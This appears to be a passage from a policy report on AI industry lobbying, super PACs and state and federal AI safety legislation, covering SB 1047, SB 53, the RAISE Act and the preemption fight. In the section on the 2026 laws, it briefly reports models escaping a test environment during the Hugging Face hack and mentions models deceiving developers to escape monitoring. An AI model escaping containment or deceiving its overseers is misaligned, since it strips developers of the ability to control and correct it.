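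The threat of spending remains. The Intercept counted $34 million in the Leading the Future network's accounts in late October, according to Bot Mutiny, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz could easily give more. This money should worry legislators most in the primaries for the 2028 elections, because advertising works better in primaries and a national swing between the parties cannot help them there.

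### What would confirm or refute deterrence

The best evidence would be messages, written at the time, showing that a threat of spending led a legislator to abandon a specific AI provision she had publicly supported. Testimony from several of her staff would be nearly as good. A consultant's claim that a fund scared her would be weaker evidence, because consultants have a financial interest in appearing intimidating.

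Researchers could also compare legislators who are retiring with those who face a contested primary, since a super PAC can do little to someone who is not running again. If threats work, members who announce their retirement should become more willing to sponsor strict AI bills, while similar colleagues who are running should not. To rule out a general change in retiring members' behaviour, researchers could also check whether the same gap appears on subjects where no super PAC has made threats.

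Brockman's withdrawal provides another test of whether the threat deterred legislators. The news suddenly made Leading the Future look weaker, so if fear had been holding legislators back, strict bills should have gained new sponsors soon afterwards, chiefly among members facing difficult primaries. A rise among both safe and exposed members would suggest that public opinion or recent AI incidents had moved them. If exposed members sponsored strict bills as often as safe ones before the threat appeared, while it lasted and after it weakened, the case for deterrence would be hard to defend. Researchers should apply the same tests to Public First by tracking support for preemption before and after its launch.

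## AI safety bills in California and New York

In September 2025 California passed the first state law requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. New York followed in December. The AI super PACs arrived too late to explain most of what happened to these laws, but lobbying, expert advice and philanthropic support were present from the start. These efforts are also better documented than usual, because companies and trade groups put their requests in letters that can be compared with later drafts.

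### SB 1047 and its backers

California's first attempt, SB 1047, came from Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) considered that April covered any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or likely to perform as well as such a model. Before training a covered model, the bill required a developer to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it could rule out dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon capable of mass casualties. A developer that could not certify this had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down, withhold it if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and report any safety incident within 72 hours.

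The state could fine a developer up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion on that basis, the maximum fines were $100 million and $300 million.

In California, a bill's sponsors include the outside groups that propose and campaign for it. SB 1047's three outside sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story* credits them with much of the bill's detail and support. The action fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the charity that organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Open Philanthropy had funded the charity, whose director, Dan Hendrycks, also advised Elon Musk's AI company on safety.

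Wiener had attended gatherings in San Francisco where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed the future of AI, so he probably needed little persuading. The sponsors gave him expertise that a state senator's office rarely has, which is the kind of subsidy Hall and Deardorff describe. Open Philanthropy's grants helped build one of the groups that supplied this expertise, but they aren't evidence that the foundation asked for any provision of the bill.

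KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reports that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, and that OpenAI hired its first lobbyist in Sacramento that spring. Venture capital firms, trade groups, members of Congress and San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed the bill. Pluribus News reports that opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one in a Senate tally. The Senate still passed the bill 29 to 9.

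### What Anthropic asked for in 2024

The fullest record of a company's requests on SB 1047 comes from Anthropic. On 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as written, but would support it if legislators made all the changes it proposed.

Anthropic's main objection was that the state could punish a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It wanted companies to write and publish their own safety plans, with the state mostly checking that they were honest about them. If a poor plan led to a catastrophe, the company would share liability. Anthropic also asked the committee to abolish a planned state office called the Frontier Model Division, remove references to perjury, and extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days.

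Wiener accepted many of these requests on 15 August. Nathan Calvin, then at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, lists the changes in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Civil penalties would now apply only to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk to public safety. The amendments removed the perjury clause and the new division, though an existing agency would take over the division's main duties. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance", and, as Anthropic had proposed, the quality of their safety plans would help determine whether they had done so.

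Wiener kept the 72-hour deadline and a requirement for cloud companies to check who their large customers were, both of which Anthropic had opposed. He also kept compulsory audits and let the state set binding rules for the auditors. Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version. The company now thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh" its costs, but was not certain.

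The amendments match the letter so closely that Anthropic very probably influenced the text, though Calvin also credits academics, open-source developers and other companies. Anthropic used its technical knowledge and the prospect of a leading developer's support to get a weaker bill. If Meta had sent the same letter, safety campaigners would probably have called it industry pressure, and they should describe Anthropic's the same way.

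### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the amended bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that it could give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered models according to their size and cost, when smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on enough evidence about what AI could do. He accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act.

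Newsom's first objection does not explain the veto very well, because a year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. That law focuses even more on the largest developers, because it adds a $500 million revenue threshold. By then, Wiener had dropped the liability provisions, the duty to hold back dangerous models and the largest penalties. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more to Newsom than he said. But he had also complained that the first bill lacked evidence, and by 2025 he had an expert report.

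Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* says that Newsom "buckled under industry pressure". The veto meets the first two parts of the test because the companies lobbied for it and got it, but it doesn't meet the third. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has good reason to protect such an industry even if it gives him nothing. Members of his own party also objected to the bill. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) wrote to the speaker of the State Assembly that there were still "substantial problems with the underlying construct of the bill". The veto was the most important decision in the history of these bills, but only the order of events connects it to the lobbying.

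### How SB 53 shrank

After the veto, Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to lead a study of how to regulate advanced models. Wiener returned in February 2025 with SB 53. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes it as largely a whistleblower bill at that stage. The study came out in June, and in July Wiener expanded SB 53 to carry out some of the study's recommendations.

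The July text required large developers to publish a detailed safety plan, report on the risks of each new model and tell the state about serious incidents within 15 days, but it did not require them to meet any particular safety standard. This was close to what Anthropic had wanted in 2024, except that Anthropic also wanted companies to share liability for catastrophes. Wiener had therefore given up most of SB 1047 before the trade groups wrote their first detailed letter about the July text. The governor had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener did not need further lobbying to take that into account.

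Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Anthropic supported it, as did several AI safety groups, including Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Supporters also included the state's main labour federation, children's advocates and the University of California, so the coalition extended well beyond the AI-risk donors' grantees.

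In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) strengthened the bill, chiefly by adding independent audits from 2030. It also exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue, a figure Anthropic had used that month in its own proposal for a transparency law. On 5 September, Wiener narrowed the bill. The committee (2025) lists more than ten cuts and states that their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". Wiener removed the audits, raised the revenue threshold to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the new threshold.

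Several cuts match requests in a July letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups. The groups objected to letting the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered, and Wiener replaced that power with a yearly recommendation to the legislature. They also asked for simpler definitions, less detailed disclosures and some protection for companies that unintentionally made false statements. They got most of this.

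Wiener cut whistleblower protections further than the trade groups' letter had asked. The groups did not want the law to define contractors as employees, but they suggested wording that would still have protected both. The September text left contractors out, as Anthropic had wanted SB 1047 to do.

Wiener refused two of the trade groups' requests. They wanted the law to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and they quoted Newsom's veto message in support. They also wanted 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They still opposed the bill unless he amended it again.

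The removal of the audits is the best evidence from the three bills that industry opposition weakened a law. The committee's staff attributed the change to opponents at the time, and expert advice cannot explain it, because Newsom's study had favoured independent evaluation. The staff described opposition, but it is much harder to say how far money made that opposition effective.

The disclosed sums are small. In the first half of 2025, the Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying in California, the Computer & Communications Industry Association $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. These totals cover many technology bills, not just SB 53. They also exclude the third quarter, when Wiener made his cuts and lobbying probably peaked.

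OpenAI tried another approach in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), a letter asking Newsom to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter did not mention SB 53. The bill's September text let a state office accept federal rules in place of some of California's, but only if they were at least as strict. This gave OpenAI a small part of what it wanted, but the committee's account does not connect the provision to the letter.

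Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The trade groups made their main requests in July, before Leading the Future launched, so ordinary lobbying explains the September cuts better than fear of the new super PAC does.

### New York copies California

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, in June 2025. The official sponsors of a New York bill are legislators, so the bill doesn't show which outside groups helped write it or who funded those groups.

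The original act required developers to adopt a safety plan before releasing a model, review the plan every year and report incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a complete rewrite that copied California's SB 53 almost word for word, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says she reportedly threatened to veto the bill if legislators refused. The two sides agreed on a compromise that used much of California's text but kept some of the legislators' provisions, including the 72-hour deadline. Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that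 the legislature would amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026.

Hochul's official reason was that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That could justify clearer definitions, but it is a weaker reason for cutting the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million, because the original amounts were already specific.

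The act moved toward the industry's position after Leading the Future had launched, so it passes the first two parts of the test. But most of the weaker terms came from SB 53, which California had already passed. The concessions that trade groups won in Sacramento therefore appeared in New York's law too, whether or not anyone asked Hochul for them. She had other reasons to copy SB 53. Companies find it easier to comply with two similar laws, and President Trump had just issued an executive order against state AI laws, which made an unusually strict law riskier to defend.

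A researcher could learn more by comparing Hochul's first proposal with SB 53 line by line. They could then check any departure that favoured developers against the letters and meetings of companies that lobbied her office in autumn 2025.

### Requests and changes side by side

The table lists the main changes beside the requests they matched. A match does not show that the request caused the change.

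| Bill | Provision | Earlier text | Later text | Whose stated request it matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Penalties before any harm | Allowed | Only for an imminent risk | Anthropic, in large part |
| SB 1047, August 2024 | Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care | Anthropic |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Duties before release | Hold back dangerous models | Publish risk assessments | Anthropic, in large part |
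| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Liability for catastrophes | Depended on the care taken | No provision | Not Anthropic, which wanted liability |
| SB 1047 to SB 53 | Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Anthropic, for the 15 days |
| SB 53, July 2025 | Revenue threshold | None | $100 million | Anthropic |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million | Opponents in general, according to the committee |
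| SB 53, September 2025 | Independent audits | From 2030 | None | Opponents in general, according to the committee |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Opponents in general, according to the committee |
| SB 53, September 2025 | Attorney general may redefine who is covered | Yes | No | California Chamber of Commerce and trade groups |
| RAISE Act, 2026 | Size threshold | Computing power | $500 million in revenue | Hochul, following California |
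| RAISE Act, 2026 | Maximum penalties | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Hochul, in large part |
| RAISE Act, 2026 | Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | Legislators, against Hochul's first proposal |

Anthropic appears more often than any other company, partly because it published unusually detailed requests. OpenAI, Google and Meta may have asked for as much in private meetings. A match between a company's request and a bill's text also proves little about influence. Anthropic requested the 15-day deadline for SB 1047 in 2024 and Wiener refused, but the same number appeared in SB 53 a year later. He may have remembered Anthropic's letter, or he may have reached the same compromise independently.

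### Budgets, ambitions and experts

Concern about state spending explains very little. The August 2024 changes to SB 1047 came out of the committee that reviews what bills cost, and Calvin writes that some people had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". But the same amendments expanded the bill's oversight board from five members to nine, and lower penalties don't save the state money. Both California bills also kept plans for a public computing cluster, which would probably cost the state far more than a small office.

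The governors' ambitions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Many people expected Newsom to run for president, and Hochul faced re-election in 2026. Most voters favour AI regulation, which gave both governors a reason to sign something, while employers and possible donors gave them a reason to keep it light. A weak law that sounded strong would satisfy both groups. This explanation overlaps with the influence of money, because a governor planning a campaign has to think about who will pay for it. Newsom did support some AI regulation, and said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the month before the veto.

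Expert opinion explains much of SB 53's basic design, including its transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but not its revenue threshold. Newsom's study warned against basing the law's coverage on a developer's size, since small companies such as DeepSeek in China can build powerful models. Wiener used a revenue threshold anyway, to spare start-ups.

State AI legislation may also have prompted political spending. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that the super PAC Leading the Future was a direct response to Anthropic's support for state bills and might never have existed without that support. Kovacevich is not a neutral source, since his group opposed both California bills. But his account fits the dates, as Anthropic was involved in state legislation a full year before Leading the Future launched.

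### Both laws in 2026

OpenAI lobbied against California's SB 53 in 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and by August OpenAI wanted it to be stricter. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, the company asked the state to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to require stronger cybersecurity.

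A month earlier, OpenAI had learned that the models behind the Hugging Face hack had escaped from a test environment. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft also covered property damage, but Wiener cut that provision in September. A break-in that injured nobody would therefore probably not be reportable as a loss of control, although a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can be reportable under a separate category.

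Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new duties, if they eventually applied to more companies, could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that they might still be necessary. OpenAI had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb such costs. As long as the $500 million threshold stands, the duties would fall mainly on OpenAI and its largest rivals.

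The hack explains OpenAI's change of position much better than Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action do. It happened only weeks before the request, it embarrassed OpenAI in particular, and the new duties address the same kind of failure. A critic of the safety side could still attribute the change to Anthropic's money, because it came after the gifts.

New York's amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the same date, California's technology department must advise the legislature on whether to change which developers SB 53 covers. This gives companies and safety groups another chance to argue over the thresholds. California's emergency services office must also begin publishing yearly summaries of incidents that developers report. These summaries will give legislators their first official evidence of how much the 2025 definitions leave out.

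## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress can override California's and New York's AI safety laws, either by passing a law that conflicts with them or by barring states from regulating AI at all. The industry side has wanted Congress to bar state regulation since at least the spring of 2025. Congress has refused twice, and the proposals now before it are very different from the first.

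Suppose a state requires AI developers to report dangerous incidents within 24 hours. A federal moratorium on state AI laws would suspend that requirement, and developers would not have to report incidents to anyone. If Congress instead set a national deadline of 72 hours, the effect would depend on whether the federal rule was a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling would prevent the state from enforcing its 24-hour deadline, while a floor would let the state keep it and apply the 72-hour deadline only where states had nothing stricter. A moratorium would end the patchwork of state rules that the industry complains about without replacing them, but a floor would leave the patchwork in place.

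### The ban in the budget bill

In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation to President Trump's tax and spending bill. The move surprised people who follow the technology industry, Fortune (2025) reported. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea a year earlier. According to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, preempting state laws without replacing them was unprecedented, and the ban got further than many of its supporters expected. The House passed the bill 215 to 214 without a separate vote on the ban. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it.

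The ban was a top priority for Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta pressed the Senate to adopt it, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Two members of the administration, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks, publicly supported it.

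It is hard to tell how much the companies spent on this fight. *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes, Big Tech's Lobbying* (Minkin) links the ban to $36 million of lobbying by eight companies in the first half of 2025. But $5.4 million of that came from ByteDance, which was also fighting a law requiring it to sell TikTok. Axios (2025) reports that Meta's lobbying spending fell from $8 million in the first quarter to $5.8 million in the second, when the ban was before Congress.

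Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $360,000 to $910,000 over the same two quarters, and it listed the bill's AI provisions among the subjects it lobbied on. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ban. But Meta, Amazon and Google together spent nearly 15 times as much on lobbying as Anthropic did in the later quarter.

### How a close fight ended 99 to 1

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, though the industry had seemed close to winning two days earlier.

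Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority but excludes provisions that do not affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of receiving federal money. The text changed several times in a month.

| 2025 | Proposal | Terms for the states |
|---|---|---|
| May | House bill | No enforcement of AI laws for ten years |
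| Early June | Cruz's first version | States that regulate AI lose access to a $42 billion broadband programme |
| Late June | Cruz's revision | States that regulate AI lose access to a new $500 million fund |
| 29 June | Deal between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn | Five years, with exemptions for some laws |
| 1 July | Final Senate bill | No restriction |

Attaching the ban to broadband money got around the budget rule, but Axios (2025) reported that the tactic backfired. Opponents warned that even the revised text put all $42 billion of the broadband money at risk, which gave governors a reason to object regardless of their views on AI. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed the ban, according to *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement from the Senate Commerce Committee's Democratic members. Labour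 unions, religious organisations and more than 100 consumer and children's groups also campaigned against it.

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the ban's most vocal critic in her party. But Axios (2025) reported on 26 June that she had privately offered Cruz a shorter ban with exemptions. Three days later they agreed on five years, with exemptions for laws protecting children online and artists' voices and likenesses. She accepted partly because she thought it would help her bill on children's online safety get through Cruz's committee, according to a Politico report cited in Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

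The exemptions covered only laws that did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That night LawAI, a legal research group, argued in an analysis that the text would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn cared about. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, from the R Street Institute, defended the deal, but advocacy groups sent LawAI's analysis to Senate leaders the next day. Meanwhile Steve Bannon, a populist broadcaster, and Mike Davis, a conservative activist, reportedly called Blackburn's office to object. She abandoned the deal that evening and joined Democrats in moving to strike the ban.

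Democrats and their allies held 47 Senate seats, so they needed only four Republicans to remove the ban. Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson had already rebelled, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Blackburn was the fourth, and Susan Collins also joined. Once the ban was sure to fail, other Republicans had little reason to defend it. Cruz himself voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis voted to keep it.

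The final vote is therefore almost useless for measuring influence. Senators who received a great deal of industry money voted the same way as those who received none. This does not prove that money doesn't matter, because the vote does not show which senators would have accepted the ban two days earlier.

### Why the industry lost

The ten-year ban the industry asked for was so broad that it united groups with little else in common. It threatened state laws on child safety, deepfakes, consumer protection and music, as well as catastrophic risk. Some opponents also had concentrated interests. Tennessee's musicians had as clear a stake in keeping the ELVIS Act as Meta had in getting rid of state rules, so Olson's theory does not predict an easy win for the companies.

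Republicans were divided too. Thierer told AP that hostility to big technology companies was "the differentiating factor". Davis said he had texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz. That is Davis's own account, but Axios (2025) reported that Trump never said anything specific about the ban in public. This fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that existing policy usually survives when the president does not push to change it.

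AI safety groups deserve some of the credit. LawAI's analysis was the kind of help Hall and Deardorff describe, because it gave a senator who already wanted to protect certain laws a reason to think the deal would not do so. But Bannon and Davis were pressing her at the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered more.

Transformer argued that a ban limited to laws on extreme risks, such as California's failed SB 1047, would have passed. Nobody can test this, but Blackburn's willingness to freeze those laws if children and artists were protected supports it. The vote was better evidence of the strength of the coalition against technology companies than of support for rules on catastrophic risk.

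### The defence bill and Trump's order

By August 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing the White House and Congress to block state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Leading the Future launched that month, too late to influence the July vote, but the defeat gave its donors a reason to think lobbying was not enough.

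In November, Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. This time they wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The White House backed the attempt, and Build American AI, the Leading the Future network's non-profit, planned to spend millions promoting a federal standard. Lobbying firms reported a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the fourth quarter, 38 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. That total includes work on many subjects besides preemption.

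An opinion article in UnHerd (2025) said the opposition still ranged from progressive Democrats to Bannon, Hawley, Paul and Republican governors such as Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. The attempt to add preemption to the defence bill failed, even though members of Congress already knew that Leading the Future planned to spend heavily on the midterms. This is some evidence against the idea that the group could frighten Congress. But a defence bill needs broad support, which made its managers wary of anything controversial.

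Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. Issue One counts the order among the technology industry's biggest wins. The order did not suspend any state law, so Issue One goes too far in describing it as imposing a moratorium on AI regulation. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to suspend state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

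Trump went from silence in June to an order in December. In between, the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and Leading the Future began raising money, but neither seems to have prompted the shift. Minkin reported in July, before either happened, that Trump was already preparing to withhold federal AI funds from states with restrictive AI laws. Earlier gifts to MAGA Inc. may have influenced him, as may Sacks, who had supported preemption all along.

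### Pressure on Utah, Florida and Colorado

The administration also tried to stop new state laws before they passed, including in Republican states. In February 2026, the White House told leaders of Utah's Senate that it strongly opposed a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative and former Google employee, and that amendments could not fix it. The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to publish plans for protecting the public and children. It failed to become law, even though Trump's December order had proposed that a future federal law not override state child-safety rules.

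In Florida, Governor DeSantis wanted new protections for people who use AI, especially children, and argued that an executive order could not stop a state from legislating. The state Senate passed a bill early in 2026. The House did not take it up, and its speaker, Daniel Perez, thought the federal government should set AI policy. DeSantis had a national following, unlike Utah's governor, but the White House did not need to win him over as long as one chamber refused to act.

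Both outcomes suited the industry, but they are poor evidence that its money influenced state legislators, because Republican leaders had good reasons to avoid a fight with Trump even without donations from AI companies. If donors affected these outcomes, they probably did so by influencing the White House.

Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued Democratic-controlled Colorado over its 2024 AI Act, which regulated AI used in important decisions such as hiring. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Polis had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it, and legislators had already delayed it once.

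In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would preempt state laws like Colorado's where they conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC had no such power.

### From ceiling to floor

By 2026, the debate in Congress had moved from banning state rules to replacing them with federal ones. In March, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined federal duties for developers of the most advanced models with three years of preemption.

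Critics of the companies objected to the bipartisan draft bill. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said it "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

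Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. The bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for incident reporting, independent auditing or transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors and apply general laws such as those on fraud. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law as the kind of statutes the preemption clause targets.

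This was close to the deal Blackburn had been willing to make a year earlier, except that the federal government would now regulate catastrophic risk itself. In some respects, its rules would be stricter than California's. The bill would require large developers to undergo yearly independent audits, which Wiener had removed from SB 53, and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also cover some companies that avoid California's heaviest duties because their annual revenue is below the state's $500 million threshold. A developer with $200 million in annual revenue, for example, would count as large under the federal bill if it had spent $2 billion on AI over three years.

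AI companies lobbied heavily while these bills were being developed. Six of the largest, including OpenAI and Anthropic, paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, according to Issue One. That figure does not show what each company asked Obernolte and Trahan to change.

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline that calls for "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does. The outline leaves open the difficult question of who decides which law is more protective. For example, a state law might have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal law but smaller penalties, and a company could argue that the state law was weaker overall.

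### What the networks and the new Congress want

Leading the Future has changed its language more than its main demand, which is still a single national framework. It began by attacking the "patchwork" of state rules and now also talks about strong guardrails. Hashim and Irwin described its position in October as preemption without an equivalent federal standard, and called that untenable because voters want regulation. The network would dispute this description, since it says it wants federal rules. Endorsing a bill with duties as heavy as the FRONTIER Act's would be good evidence that its position had really changed.

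Public First has had less need to change its position, since its original one was compatible with either the July bill or a federal minimum that states could exceed. It is less clear whether the group would accept a strong federal standard that states could not exceed, since California or New York might later want to go further.

A broad moratorium has little chance in the new Congress, which takes office in January 2027. *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026) calls requirements like those in the original FRONTIER Act "table stakes" and proposes to strengthen them. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will probably need Republican support, and Trump can veto anything that passes. If the two sides cannot agree, the state laws will stay in force unless a court strikes them down. Delay therefore helps the safety side, although people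 in states without such laws get no new protection.

### Applying the three-part test

The table applies the same questions to both sides and counts lobbying and grants as well as super PAC money.

| Decision | Which side it favoured | After that side's money? | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate removes the ban, July 2025 | Safety | Yes | Governors, child-safety groups and populist Republicans |
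| Defence bill attempt fails, late 2025 | Safety | Yes | The same coalition, and the need for broad support |
| Trump's order, December 2025 | Industry, in part | Yes | Plans the administration already had in July |
| Utah and Florida bills fail, 2026 | Industry | Yes | State Republicans' deference to Trump |
| Colorado rewrites its law, May 2026 | Industry | Yes | Polis's earlier doubts |
| FRONTIER Act introduced, July 2026 | Both, in part | Yes | State safety laws and the need for votes from both parties |
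| Trahan proposes a floor, November 2026 | Safety | Yes | The Democrats' election victory |

Both sides have been spending money throughout, so nearly every decision passes the second part of the test. The third part therefore matters most, and none of the decisions clearly passes it. The July bill is the most interesting case for the safety side. It includes independent evaluation, large penalties and a federal power to suspend dangerous models, all of which Anthropic has asked for, and Anthropic had given Public First Action its first $20 million five months earlier. The overlap between the bill and Anthropic's requests is a reason to suspect influence but does not prove it, because state laws already contained some of these ideas and the bill's Republican sponsors wanted preemption in return.

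Trahan says her revision reflects months of feedback from many groups. If her office published those comments, researchers could compare them with the June, July and November texts, as McKay did with health reform.

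## The design of AI oversight bodies

Federal AI rules need an enforcer, whether they limit how strict state laws can be or set a minimum for them. A company that loses the argument over the rules can still regain much of what it lost by influencing how the enforcer is designed. For example, a requirement for "independent testing" constrains a developer very little if the developer can choose and pay the tester and release the model regardless of the results.

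### Whom each choice helps

| Choice | Suits large developers | Suits small developers | Suits the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Testers they choose and pay | A government office that charges nothing | Testers who do not depend on the developer |
| Whether testing is compulsory | Voluntary, with official approval as a reward | Voluntary | Compulsory for dangerous models |
| Who can block a release | A court, on strong proof | A court that decides quickly | An agency that can act at once, with a right of appeal |
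| Who pays for and staffs the office | Companies, through fees and loaned staff | Taxpayers | Taxpayers, at salaries that attract experts |
| Which firms the rules cover | Many firms, with light duties | Only the largest firms | Any firm whose model could do great harm |

The last row is the least obvious. Suppose an audit costs $5 million a year regardless of the company's size. That is 0.05 per cent of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 10 per cent for one that takes in $50 million, so the larger company may gladly pay if its small competitor has to pay too. Exempting small firms removes the larger company's advantage but can leave a gap in safety. VandeHei and Allen (2026) point out in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and modify.

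### From the AI Safety Institute to the Super Intelligence Force

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards and is not a regulator. It could test a model only if the developer agreed, and it could not block the model's release. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in its first year, half the size of Anthropic's first gift to Public First Action.

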